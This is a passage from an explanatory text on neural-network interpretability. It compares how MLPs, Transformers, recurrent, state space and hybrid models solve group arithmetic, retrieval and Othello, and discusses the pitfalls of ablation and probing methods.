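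Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained MLPs and Transformers on seven groups, with four seeds for each combination. They proposed that all the networks use a generalised Clock. It relies on what mathematicians call a representation ρ, which assigns a matrix to each operation so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining operations. The proposed algorithm has three steps:

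1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. Score each candidate c by multiplying ρ(ab) by the inverse of ρ(c) and adding up the diagonal of the result.

The score is highest when c is the right answer, because the last multiplication then gives the identity matrix. For clock arithmetic, the matrices are rotations and the score is 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the Clock algorithm's score for one circle.

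A group has several basic, or irreducible, representations, which take the place of frequencies. For permutations of five objects, the simplest is the sign, which is +1 if the permutation takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. Another, the standard representation, uses 4 × 4 matrices. In the MLP that Chughtai and colleagues examined most closely, 7 of the 128 hidden units were used for the sign, 119 for the standard representation, and 2 were always off.

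Removing the part of the hidden activity that encodes ρ(ab) for the standard representation raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55. That part accounted for only 11.3% of the variation in the standard units, so a component can evidently be essential to a network's answers even when it explains little of the network's activity.

The MLPs and transformers used circuits from the same family but differed in which ones they learned. In 50 runs with different random seeds on permutations of five objects, the MLP usually learned the sign and standard representations, sometimes learned others, and never learned the one with 6 × 6 matrices. Transformers consistently learned fewer representations than MLPs, even though they had more parameters. The networks generally learned the sign representation first, but the order otherwise varied. Chughtai and colleagues call this evidence for weak universality,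 in which networks share general principles, and against strong universality, in which they share particular features and circuits.

### A rival account of the same networks

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) repeated the MLP experiments for permutations of five and six objects and reached a different conclusion. It found no sign that the networks multiply matrices, apart from the 1×1 matrices of the sign representation. Instead, the units seemed to check simple facts about where objects end up.

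Suppose a unit checks whether the combined permutation moves the object in place 5 to place 1. The first permutation moves it from place 5 to some place k, so the second has to move whatever is in place k to place 1. In Stander and colleagues' example, the unit receives a number from each permutation:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the first permutation moves the object to this place | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
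| If the second permutation moves an object from this place to place 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The two numbers add up to 0 exactly when the places match, so any other total rules this move out. The ReLU turns negative totals into 0, so the network needs another unit with the signs reversed to detect them. Units for all 25 combinations of starting and final place are enough to identify the permutation. Each check picks out a set of permutations called a coset. The units for the sign work the same way. A pair of them is essentially Network 2 from the XOR example, because it detects whether exactly one of the two permutations is odd.

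Stander and colleagues tested this account by changing the networks. Reversing the sign of the numbers from one permutation should stop them from cancelling, and accuracy fell to 0%. Reversing both should do no harm, and accuracy stayed at 100%. They also replaced the ReLU with an absolute value, which makes negative totals positive instead of setting them to zero. Changing a network's nonlinear function after training normally worsens its performance, but the average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³.

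Chughtai and colleagues' algorithm doesn't predict that improvement. Much of their evidence also fits the rival account, because counting the cosets that two permutations share gives scores that correlate with theirs. Stander and colleagues make the better case about what the units do, though they didn't repeat every ablation. The two teams were careful and studied the same small networks with every input available, but they still disagreed about the algorithm, much as the theoretical results on identifying algorithms would suggest. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) then proposed a third account and supported it by using it to prove lower bounds on the networks' performance.

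The accounts agree more about which representation a unit's weights are associated with than about how the unit uses it. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) proves that, in an idealised form of training, every unit almost surely settles on a single irreducible representation. The set of representations used across the network still varies with the random seed, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists this as an open problem.

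### Fixed points in recurrent networks

Researchers often describe recurrent networks by how their state changes rather than by what each unit computes. A fixed point is a state that stays the same as long as the input does. Take a network with one unit:

rₜ = tanh(2rₜ₋₁ + xₜ)

The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. With no input, the network has fixed points at about −0.96, 0 and 0.96. The outer two are stable because nearby states move towards them. The middle one is unstable, since a state of 0.01 becomes 0.02 at the next step and keeps growing towards 0.96. The network can therefore remember one bit by staying at one of the two stable points. If its state is −0.96 and it receives a single input of 3, the state jumps to 0.80 and then settles at 0.96.

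In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) trained large populations of recurrent networks on three tasks. They used fixed points to compare networks with different architectures and activation functions, the nonlinear functions their units apply. One task, context-dependent integration, requires a network to add up one stream of input over time while ignoring another.

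They found that representational geometry, the pattern of distances among a network's states, varied considerably with the architecture and the activation function, but the arrangement of fixed points varied far less. Their method could compare only networks with the same number of fixed points, though the vast majority of networks trained on the same task met that condition.

This agreement is about how a network stores and updates information, and it doesn't show what each unit does. A network with a hundred units can have the same arrangement of states as the one-unit memory, with two stable states and an unstable one between them, while every unit takes part in all three.

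The networks above may have shared those fixed points because ordinary training favours them, rather than because the tasks require them. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) trained networks one after another, penalising each new one if a linear map could predict its activity from that of earlier ones. Across all the tasks tested, the resulting networks held information in patterns of activity that changed over time, rather than in fixed-point attractors. Some did better than the usual solutions in difficult conditions unlike those in training.

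Other experiments have found that networks can solve the same task in different ways without being trained to differ. *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2023) studied recurrent networks that update continuously. Some stored numbers in the timing of an oscillation, but others didn't. The experimenters deliberately avoided settings that favour oscillations, so oscillations appear to be one solution among several rather than a requirement of the task.

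In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), networks trained on the same task with the same loss also developed different internal structures, but in most runs the units that produced the slow theta rhythm remained relatively independent of the others.

### Counting with and without a running total

*Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (Grant, 2025) compares recurrent networks with Transformers on predicting the next token in sequences where the right token depends on a number that is never stated. For example, a task might show several items and then require the same number of responses.

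An obvious algorithm keeps a running count. Grant looked for such a count using a form of interchange intervention that first searches for suitable directions in the network's activations. If part of the activations holds a count of 3, replacing it with the part that holds 5 in another sequence should make the network continue as if it had counted five items.

The recurrent networks could develop variables that behaved much like this, but the variables were graded, so they only approximated the exact counts of a symbolic program. The match ranged from very good to a complete failure, depending on the network's architecture, its size and the details of the task.

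Shallow Transformers used very different solutions. Grant proved that without enough attention layers, they can't use a state that accumulates from one position to the next. A single-layer network, for instance, has to compute what it needs from the original tokens every time. No component of a shallow Transformer corresponds to the running count in a recurrent network, even if both always give the right answer.

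The arithmetic networks come closest to having single units whose role recurs across architectures, since most first-layer units work with one frequency or one representation. But a researcher can't infer from this specialisation alone which frequency a unit in another network will use, or what the unit computes with it.

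## Ablation: disabling parts of trained networks

Researchers could describe the arithmetic networks with formulas because they could test them on every possible input. A language model has billions of weights and too many possible inputs to test, so researchers often start by disabling components and measuring what the model can no longer do. If disabling a few components in each of two differently built models removes the same ability, those components may have the same role.

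### What to put in a component's place

Researchers disable a component by replacing its output. Zero ablation replaces it with zero, mean ablation with the component's average activation over many inputs, and resampling ablation with the component's activation on a randomly chosen input. Resampling ablation is therefore an interchange intervention with a random source.

The choice matters even in Network 1, the XOR network that counts how many of its inputs are on and corrects the count when both are. Its both-on unit outputs 1 for (1,1) and 0 for the other three input pairs, so its average output is ¼.

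| Both-on unit | (0,0) | (0,1) | (1,0) | (1,1) | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Set to zero | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Set to its mean | −½ | ½ | ½ | 1½ | 0.75 |
| Resampled | 0 or −2 | 1 or −1 | 1 or −1 | 2 or 0 | 1.5 |

Zero ablation suggests that the unit matters only for (1,1), because the unit already outputs zero on the other inputs. Mean ablation makes all four answers wrong by giving the unit a value it never normally takes. Resampling uses only values the unit actually takes, but often pairs them with the wrong input.

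Suppose another network has a component that always outputs 5, and the next layer relies on that constant. Zeroing the component could ruin the network, while mean ablation and resampling would change nothing. Zero ablation measures how much the network depends on everything the component supplies, including constants. Mean ablation measures how much the network depends on the way the component's output varies between inputs. Resampling measures how much it depends on the output fitting the current input, and keeps the component's values within their normal range. The choice of inputs for the mean or the resampling also matters, because the replacement still carries whatever those inputs have in common.

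The differences can be large in practice. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, disabled a set of channels in a small Mamba model by fixing the gate that scales their output. Setting the gate to zero raised the loss by 3.76 nats more than doing the same to random channels. Fixing the gate's input at one raised it by 26.62 nats more. (Each extra nat divides the probability given to the right token by about 2.7.)

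All three kinds of ablation show how much a particular trained network depends on a component, while retraining shows whether a network could learn the task without it.

### Finding two heads in a Transformer

The most detailed comparison of this kind, *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025), covers a Transformer, two state space models and a hybrid. It examines why state space models match Transformers on many tests of knowledge but do worse on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects.

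In MMLU, the model must answer with a letter from A to D, so it has to match its chosen option to the right letter. The researchers compared MMLU with six "knowledge" tests, which measure the probability the model assigns to each complete answer. These tests require much less retrieval of information from earlier in the prompt.

The researchers began with the Transformer, Llama-3.1-8B, and removed its 32 layers one at a time, starting with the last. The rest of the network can still run because each layer only adds to the residual stream. Scores on the knowledge tests declined steadily, but the MMLU score stayed roughly level until removing a single layer made it collapse.

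The researchers kept the smallest model from before the collapse, an 18-layer one. They removed and restored its layers one by one and found that the last two were both critical for MMLU. They then zeroed individual heads in those two layers to find the ones that mattered, and switched off the rest. With only one head left in each of those two layers, the model scored 66.3% on MMLU. Removing either head reduced the score to about 25%, the level expected from guessing.

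The score on the knowledge tests stayed at about 39% throughout. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the complete model scores 68.5% and guessing would give about 33%, so the pruned model's score had little room to fall. A test on the complete Llama is more convincing. Disabling 20 heads that mattered for looking up entries in a list reduced MMLU from 68.1% to 38.1%, but reduced the knowledge score only from 68.5% to 64.8%.

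### Gather and Aggregate

Bick and colleagues call the two heads a Gather Head and an Aggregate Head. In an MMLU question, each option is on its own line and ends with a newline token. The Gather Head copies information from each option's letter and text to that option's newline. At the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer, the Aggregate Head gives most of its weight to the newline of the option that fits the question and copies the information stored there.

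A state space model has no attention weights, but its equations imply something similar. If one writes out the memory hₜ step by step, the output at position t is a weighted sum of the inputs so far, and the weight on an earlier token s is

Cₜ Aₜ Aₜ₋₁ ⋯ Aₛ₊₁ Bₛ

A researcher can map which tokens influence which in a state space model, as for an attention head, and disable parts of the model in the same way. Mamba-2 groups its channels into heads, while in the original Mamba the researchers worked with single channels.

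They repeated the pruning on Falcon-Mamba-7B, which uses the original Mamba design, and on Llamba-8B, which uses Mamba-2. The table gives MMLU scores in percent after they switched off everything else in the two critical layers.

| Pruned model | Gather and Aggregate parts kept | Without Gather | Without Aggregate | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (1 head and 1 head) | 66.3 | 24.4 | 25.6 | 25.6 |
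| Llamba (1 head and 2 heads) | 58.9 | 42.2 | 38.0 | 29.8 |
| Falcon-Mamba (4 channels and 4 channels) | 52.3 | 35.9 | 39.4 | 25.0 |

Ablation scores alone would not show that these parts do the same job, so the researchers also restricted what the remaining parts could read. Gather parts could use only tokens within one option, and Aggregate parts could use only the tokens at the ends of options. They report that the restriction did not reduce accuracy on MMLU in any of the three models, so the proposed procedure is enough to produce the scores.

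Llamba's developers trained it to imitate Llama, a process called distillation, so it is not independent evidence that the two architectures arrive at the same mechanism. Its critical heads are in the same layers as Llama's. Falcon-Mamba has no such link to Llama, so the claim that state space models develop this mechanism by themselves depends mainly on eight of Falcon-Mamba's channels.

The maps of influence are also sharper for Llama. Its heads put weight on single tokens, while the state space models spread weight over neighbouring tokens as well. Bick and colleagues attribute this spread to those models' fixed-size memory and think it explains the gap on MMLU.

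To test that explanation, they put attention back into a state space model. They used a version of Llamba in which each layer had been trained separately to reproduce the corresponding layer of Llama. It scored 64% on the knowledge tests, close to Llama's 69%, but only 33% on MMLU, against Llama's 67%. They then swapped in Llama's layers one at a time, without further training. Most swaps made little difference or hurt performance, but layer 17 raised the MMLU score to 50%. Swapping in just one head from that layer, the Aggregate Head found earlier, raised it to 44%, and adding a second head brought it to 50%.

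This is good evidence that the missing ability lies largely in those heads. The swap works this directly only because each layer of this Llamba imitates a layer of Llama, so the new head receives roughly the activations it would in Llama. One couldn't simply move the head into Falcon-Mamba, which lacks this layer-by-layer match.

Another comparison changed only the format of the questions. ARC-Challenge, one of the knowledge tests, has a conversational version with the same science questions, but the model must write an answer. Disabling 20 heads in the complete Llama cut the conversational score from 84.3% to 49.3%, while the score on the ordinary version fell from 54.9% to 47.3%. The heads' importance evidently depends on how much the format makes the model look things up in the prompt.

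### The conflict with the small networks

These results seem to contradict Arora and colleagues, who found that small Transformers use two-layer induction while small Mamba networks retrieve the answer directly in one layer. Bick and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in experimental set-up. Arora and colleagues trained networks of up to three layers on artificial tasks, whereas Bick and colleagues studied full language models on ordinary benchmarks.

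A lack of layers can't be the whole explanation, because two layers are enough for induction, and Arora and colleagues' two-layer Mamba retrieved the answer in the first. Larger models may still organise the work differently, since they have many more layers and perform many other tasks.

The type of task may matter more. In the recall task, each value comes directly after its key, so Mamba's short convolution can combine the two within a layer. In an MMLU question, an option's letter may be many tokens away from the newline, too far for a four-token convolution to span. But distance doesn't fully explain the difference, since most architectures kept the same mechanism in Treecall, where the key and value can be far apart. Mamba can perform two-layer induction, though, as its Treecall results without the convolution showed.

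Much of the conflict disappears if we describe the procedure more generally. Gathering puts related information in one place, and aggregating retrieves it when needed. Under that description, all the models studied do both. Arora and colleagues themselves concluded that Mamba performs induction in this broad sense.

Falcon-Mamba and the small Mamba still seem to do these steps in different places. If Falcon-Mamba's Aggregate channels can work from the ends of the options alone, the information must have reached those positions by an earlier layer. In the small Mamba, restoring activations between the layers at the value's position recovered nothing. Repeating that position-by-position test on Falcon-Mamba with the recall task could show whether the model or the task is responsible for the difference. If Falcon-Mamba still used two layers, the model's size or training would be a likelier cause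 than the task.

### Hybrid models

Hybrid models allow a comparison within one network, because their attention and recurrent layers were trained on the same data and can divide the work. Bick and colleagues disabled nine attention heads in the hybrid Zamba2-7B, only at the last position of the prompt, where aggregation happens. The MMLU score fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while the knowledge score stayed at about 70%.

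Michalak and Abreu (2025) made a stronger claim in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* after studying two sizes of RecurrentGemma and the much larger Jamba-Mini. They hid a fact in up to 4,096 tokens of irrelevant text and asked each model for it. With every attention head disabled, all three models scored 0%. Repeating the whole text and question in the prompt, which can help recurrent models, did not restore retrieval.

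They also disabled only some of the heads, keeping those with the most concentrated attention. Their measure of concentration was the entropy of a head's attention weights a:

H = −Σ aₜ log₂ aₜ

An attention head's entropy measures how widely it spreads its weight over tokens: it is 0 when all the weight goes to one token and 10 when the weight is spread evenly over 1,024. Keeping only the five lowest-entropy heads out of 32 in each of Jamba's attention layers left retrieval nearly perfect.

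Michalak and Abreu conclude that there is "complete functional segregation", with retrieval depending exclusively on attention. Their ablations show that attention is necessary for retrieval. But they intervened only on attention, so they can't show that the recurrent layers contribute nothing to retrieval.

One of the researchers' own results suggests that the recurrent layers may help. The smaller RecurrentGemma scored 50.3% in a test with its attention intact, and 68.8% when the researchers switched attention off while the model read the prompt and back on while it answered. Only the recurrent layers could have moved information between tokens while attention was off, so they may have prepared what attention later looked up. Hiding the fact from attention during the answer reduced the score to 3.7%, which confirms that attention needs access to the fact while the model answers.

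*Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) reports the results of disabling both kinds of component in two models with fewer than a billion parameters each. Qwen3.5-0.8B interleaves 18 layers of linear attention with 6 of ordinary attention. Falcon-H1-0.5B has an attention path and a Mamba-2 path side by side in every block. This table combines the results for these models with those from Zamba2 and Jamba.

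| Model | What the researchers disabled | Change on MMLU (points) | Change on another test (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zamba2-7B | Nine attention heads | −29 | Knowledge tests: about 0 |
| Jamba-Mini | All attention | about −42 | GLUE (language understanding): −7 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | All ordinary attention layers | −27 | HellaSwag (common sense): −18 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | All linear attention layers | −24 | HellaSwag: −25 |
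| Falcon-H1-0.5B | All attention paths | −34 | HellaSwag: −14 |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | All Mamba-2 paths | −34 | HellaSwag: −25 |

In all the studies, hybrids need attention for MMLU, which fits Bick and colleagues' view that MMLU is partly a retrieval test. The results differ on how cleanly the functions separate. In Borobia and colleagues' models, removing either component reduced MMLU scores to about chance, and removing attention also considerably lowered scores on HellaSwag, one of the tests that Bick and colleagues count as knowledge.

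Ordinary text prediction depended more on the recurrent components. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, rises as a model gets worse at predicting the next token. In Falcon-H1 it rose from 5.6 to 17.7 without attention and to 295 without the Mamba-2 paths. In Qwen3.5 it rose from 7.6 to 625 without ordinary attention and to 268,337 without linear attention. However, Qwen3.5 has three times as many linear-attention layers as ordinary-attention layers, and skipping a layer also removes its MLP. The Falcon-H1 comparison is fairer because each test disables one path in every block and leaves the MLPs intact.

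Borobia and colleagues also removed random layers as a control. Average accuracy over five benchmarks was 0.210 without Qwen3.5's six attention layers and 0.206 without six random layers, so the accuracy results didn't separate the effect of losing attention from general damage. Perplexity was 625 without attention and averaged 41,154 over five random trials, but nearly all of that average came from one trial, which removed the first layer and gave 204,370. The other four trials averaged 350, so by this measure they did less harm than removing attention.

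Position in the network often mattered more than the type of component. Removing Falcon-H1's Mamba-2 paths from the first third of its blocks reduced its MMLU score from 56.8% to 25.5%, and removing the attention paths there reduced it to 27.8%. The same removals in the last third reduced it to 53.8% and 55.3%, respectively.

Differences in design may explain part of the disagreement. Borobia and colleagues used small models and short prompts and had no test like the hidden fact, so they could have missed a specialisation in retrieval. Michalak and Abreu tested retrieval thoroughly and other abilities less so, but they still found that Jamba lost much more on MMLU than on GLUE. The combined evidence supports a narrower claim than complete segregation, namely that attention is necessary for exact retrieval in several hybrids but also has other functions in at least some of them.

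### Dissociations without modules

Neuropsychologists have long debated what brain damage can show about how the mind is organised, and their objections also apply to ablation experiments. They have often taken a double dissociation, in which one patient fails only at task 1 and another only at task 2, as a sign that each task has its own module. This is stronger evidence than a single patient who fails only at task 1, since task 1 may just be harder.

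Bick and colleagues' pruning experiments have this form. Removing Llama's later layers lowered its knowledge scores but had little effect on its MMLU score. Removing one head from the pruned model then lowered the MMLU score but had little effect on the already reduced knowledge scores. These results don't show that MMLU and the knowledge tests use separate systems, because the pruned model used the same first 16 layers for both.

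Two tasks can share nearly everything and still dissociate if each depends on one small part that the other doesn't need. Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, illustrates this with food allergies. One person can eat peanuts but not prawns, and another can eat prawns but not peanuts, yet people don't have separate digestive systems for the two foods.

Damage may impair two abilities separately even when a network has no separate component for each. Some patients with brain damage have more trouble with abstract words, and others with concrete ones. In *Double dissociation without modularity*, Plaut (1995) produced both patterns by damaging a single network that reads words aloud by way of their meanings, even though it had no separate component for either kind of word.

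Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, explains how this happened. Concrete words had more features of meaning in the network than abstract words, so they relied more on a set of "clean-up" units that correct errors in meaning. Cutting the connections to these units mainly impaired performance on concrete words, while cutting connections from the letters to the hidden units mainly impaired performance on abstract words. Bullinaria thinks the disagreement is largely about whether to call the two damaged places modules.

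In 1995 Bullinaria and Chater had argued that networks without modules produce only single dissociations once they are large enough. They trained networks on regular items, which follow a common rule, and irregular ones. The networks learned the regular items first and, when damaged, lost them last. Small networks sometimes showed the opposite pattern as well, but Bullinaria treats this as an artefact of size. Each hidden unit j adds its activation multiplied by a weight, cⱼ, to an output unit's total input. If

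cⱼ / Σₖ cₖ

is greater than 1, removing that single unit can reverse the output, so the unit acts as a module of its own. This was common in a network with 30 hidden units and rare in one with 100.

Bullinaria later found an exception to his conclusion. He trained a network with 100 hidden units much more often on irregular items than on regular ones, to offset the irregular items' difficulty. When irregular items appeared about 30 times as often, light damage mostly affected the regular items and heavier damage mostly affected the irregular ones. At suitable levels of damage, the network showed a double dissociation even though it had no modules. This result required a careful balance of frequency and difficulty, but he notes that real languages may have a similar balance, because irregular words tend to survive only if people use them often.

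Chance can also produce a double dissociation. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett (1998) obtained apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism and argue that they were just the extremes of a bell curve. Anyone who damages a network in many ways and reports the most striking cases runs this risk. Bick and colleagues chose heads by the size of their effect, but they then tested the same two heads on a different task, asking the complete Llama for one entry from a list of 20 words and numbers. Accuracy was 85.6% with both heads, 76% without the Gather Head and 62% without the Aggregate Head. Luck in the original selection wouldn't explain the drops on this second task. The case for the two roles also rests on the results of restricting attention and swapping heads.

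### Lesioning a microprocessor

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested ablation on a machine that engineers already understood. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they simulated a chip used in early home computers and game consoles, which has about 3,500 transistors. They disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start each of three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

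Some transistors were essential for only one of the games. Each transistor is part of some general operation, such as adding numbers, and the games differ in how they use those operations. A researcher who knew nothing about the chip might call a transistor that is essential only for Donkey Kong a "Donkey Kong transistor." The ablation results were correct, but games were the wrong categories for describing what the transistors do.

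Benchmarks like MMLU can mislead researchers in the same way. "MMLU head" would be a poor name for the Aggregate Head, since that head also looks up numbers in a list. Bick and colleagues avoided this mistake by comparing tasks that differ in one requirement, such as the two versions of ARC-Challenge. This helps only if the researcher thinks of the right requirement to vary. Jonas and Kording's imaginary neuroscientist, for example, would have had to compare programs that add with programs that don't.

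### Self-repair

Self-repair can make an important component look unimportant in an ablation test. In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that when they disabled one attention layer in a language model, a later layer often compensated for it. They called this the Hydra effect.

Suppose one head adds 3 to the score of the right answer and a later head adds 1. If the later head adds 3 when the earlier one is disabled, the total falls only from 4 to 3. The earlier head then seems to contribute 1, although it was contributing 3.

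Chater describes a similar problem with human bodies. Someone with an injured right hand can pick fruit with the left but can't write well on a blackboard, while someone with an injured leg can write sitting down but can't pick fruit. Observers who saw only these results might infer that writing uses the hand and picking fruit uses the legs. Both activities normally use the hand and the legs, and they differ only in which injury a person can work around.

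A researcher can reduce this problem by measuring what a component adds directly to the output, before later components can respond, or by also disabling the possible substitutes. Bick and colleagues' pruning disables substitutes by removing the later layers and the other heads in the critical layers. This may be why losing one head did far more damage in the pruned Llama than in the complete model. The drop to 25% shows what the head can do when nothing else can replace it, but probably exaggerates how much the intact model depends on that head.

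Self-repair also complicates comparisons between architectures. Disabling 30 retrieval heads reduced the complete Llama-8B's MMLU score by 43% but Llamba-8B's by only 4%. Bick and colleagues infer that state space models spread retrieval over many weak heads, but other components in Llamba-8B might instead compensate better for the disabled heads. The pattern also reversed in the 3B models, where disabling ten heads reduced Llamba's score by 19% and Llama's by 12%.

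### More than one location for the same behaviour

Even if disabling certain components has a large and specific effect, others may also be responsible for the behavior. Jiang and Zhang studied what they call the state sink in Mamba. A number Δ controls how strongly each token writes to the model's memory and tends to be high at boundaries, such as newlines and the marker at the start of a text.

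In Mamba-2, all the channels in a head share one Δ. Jiang and Zhang selected heads whose Δ was unusually high at the start marker but not at other kinds of boundary (set A) and, separately, the heads with the highest activations (set B). In a model with 2.7 billion parameters, each set had 254 heads, about 5% of the total. The sets had 13 heads in common, about as many as two random sets of that size would share.

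They zeroed the output of each set and measured how much more the loss rose than when they zeroed random heads. They then repeated this with the shared heads left intact. The table gives the results in nats.

| Model and tokens predicted | Set A | Set B | A without shared heads | B without shared heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion, after the start marker | 0.81 | 3.22 | −1.11 | 2.01 |
| 1.3 billion, newlines | 1.76 | 8.24 | −1.29 | 3.53 |
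| 2.7 billion, after the start marker | 1.70 | 2.40 | 0.82 | −0.16 |
| 2.7 billion, newlines | 6.79 | 7.34 | 6.58 | 1.68 |

Disabling either complete set had an effect in every case. The shared heads explain part of this, but in every row, disabling at least one set still had a clear effect when those heads were excluded from it. A researcher who had selected only one of the sets could have called it the circuit for handling boundaries and cited a successful ablation as evidence.

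Δ, the signal that Jiang and Zhang used to choose set A, also mattered less than the heads' output. Altering Δ in those heads changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while suppressing their output raised it by between 1.5 and 7.3 nats. The intervention on Δ removed only the part that depends on the input and left a learned constant in place, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that the heads do something important that their response to boundaries doesn't reveal. Without set A, the larger model failed all 30 trials of a hidden-fact test that it normally passed every time, but it still passed all 30 without a random set of the same size.

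Two results that identify different sets of important components can both be correct. If a computation passes through several components in turn, disabling any of them will stop it, just as cutting a wire in either of two places will turn off a lamp. The ablations show that both sets contribute, so neither is the whole mechanism.

Jiang and Zhang think the problem arises because the channels in a Mamba-2 head share one Δ. They report that it doesn't affect the original Mamba, where each channel has its own Δ, or the attention heads of four Pythia models. But their hidden-fact test gives some reason to doubt that the original Mamba is unaffected, because disabling a different set of its channels, chosen only for similarly strong activation, also reduced retrieval to zero.

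They recommend selecting the components again by a different method, then disabling those that appear in only one of the two selections. In their experiments, this took just two more ablation runs. Doing this in both models would help when comparing architectures, because two researchers could otherwise find different parts of the same mechanism and conclude that the models work differently.

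## Probing: what information different networks hold

Ablation can show that a network needs a component without showing what information the component carries. To find out, researchers often train probes to predict that information from its activations. A probe needs only activations and labels, so the same method works on a Transformer, a state space model or any other network.

### Training a probe and checking it

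Researchers freeze the network, run it on labelled examples and record the activations h at one layer. A linear probe computes Wh + b to score each possible label, then predicts the label with the highest score. Training changes only W and b. A nonlinear probe is usually a small MLP. The researchers then measure how often the probe is right on new examples.

A probe can be highly accurate even if the network hasn't computed the property, because the probe itself may have learned to infer it. For example, many English words are nearly always the same part of speech, so if the activations merely identify each word, a probe could predict part of speech by memorising each word's usual label.

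Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which it kept wherever it occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The labels have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on this control task. Here are the results for two invented networks:

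| Invented network | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 90% | 5 points |
| B | 85% | 55% | 30 points |

A's higher probe accuracy may not mean that it holds more grammatical information than B. The probe on A scores 95%, but it also learns 90% of a set of arbitrary labels, so memorisation could account for most of that score. Memorisation is a less likely explanation for B's 85%. A may still hold the grammatical information, though. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, says that low selectivity means only that researchers can't tell what the probe relied on.

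Hewitt and Liang found a milder reversal between two layers of ELMo, an older recurrent language model. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 points against 31.4), perhaps because the first layer makes individual words easier to identify. The type of probe affected selectivity more than the choice of layer did. On the first layer, an MLP probe was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one, but its selectivity was just 4.5 points because it also scored 92.8% on the control labels. Two networks' scores are therefore hard to compare unless the probes are of the same type.

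Selectivity doesn't measure only the probe, however. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that prompts the language model for answers. The method scored 74.5% on random labels, which made it look like the least selective one tested, but another test in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that control accuracy may depend partly on the network's activations. If so, two architectures could differ in selectivity simply because one makes words easier to identify.

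The control also has to account for the shortcut a probe might take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will produce the right answer when the researchers insert it elsewhere. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 main probes did better than their controls.

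### Reading an Othello board

The best-known probing experiments use Othello, a two-player game on an 8 × 8 board. A player places a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show each disc's current colour.

Othello-GPT is a Transformer that learned to predict the next move from such lists. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) describes it as an eight-layer model with 25.3 million parameters, trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. No one gave it the rules or showed it a board. *Emergent World Representations* (2022), the original study, trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Nonlinear probes did far better than always guessing "empty", which would be right 52.95% of the time. Linear probes did much worse than nonlinear ones, so the network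 seemed to encode the board in a complicated way.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that the labels were the problem. The network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, and linear probes read this accurately. A later repetition in *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) gave these accuracies:

| What the probe predicts | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
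|---|---|---|
| Black, white or empty | 74.5% | 89.2% |
| Mine, theirs or empty | 98.6% | 98.5% |

A disc is white if exactly one of two statements is true: "it belongs to the opponent" and "white is about to move". Both linear and MLP probes can read each statement separately, but only the MLP probe can combine them to get the disc's color, because the combination is an XOR, which a single-layer network can't compute.

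The replication also measured how much of the board could be predicted without working out any colour changes, from facts such as who last played on a square and how long ago. The linear probe closed 92% of the gap between this baseline and perfect prediction, so the network's activations evidently reflect the colour changes too.

This history matters when comparing architectures. If one network encoded the board as "mine or theirs" and another as "black or white", linear probes for colour would give them very different scores, even though either encoding, combined with whose turn it is, determines the same board.

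### Othello in other architectures

Most Othello probing has used Transformers, from tiny ones to retrained versions of T5, LLaMA-2 and Mistral. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe works even on a one-layer network. These networks share a basic design, so their agreement is weak evidence that the task requires a representation of the board.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a wider range of networks on the same Othello games: a simple recurrent network, an LSTM, a Transformer, Mamba and Mamba-2. Each network's top prediction was a legal move about 90% of the time or more. The researchers then fine-tuned each network on small new datasets that gave every board a random label of 0 or 1, rather than training linear probes. A network that bases its learning on the board should make the same prediction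 for two lists of moves that lead to the same board, and should usually treat different boards differently.

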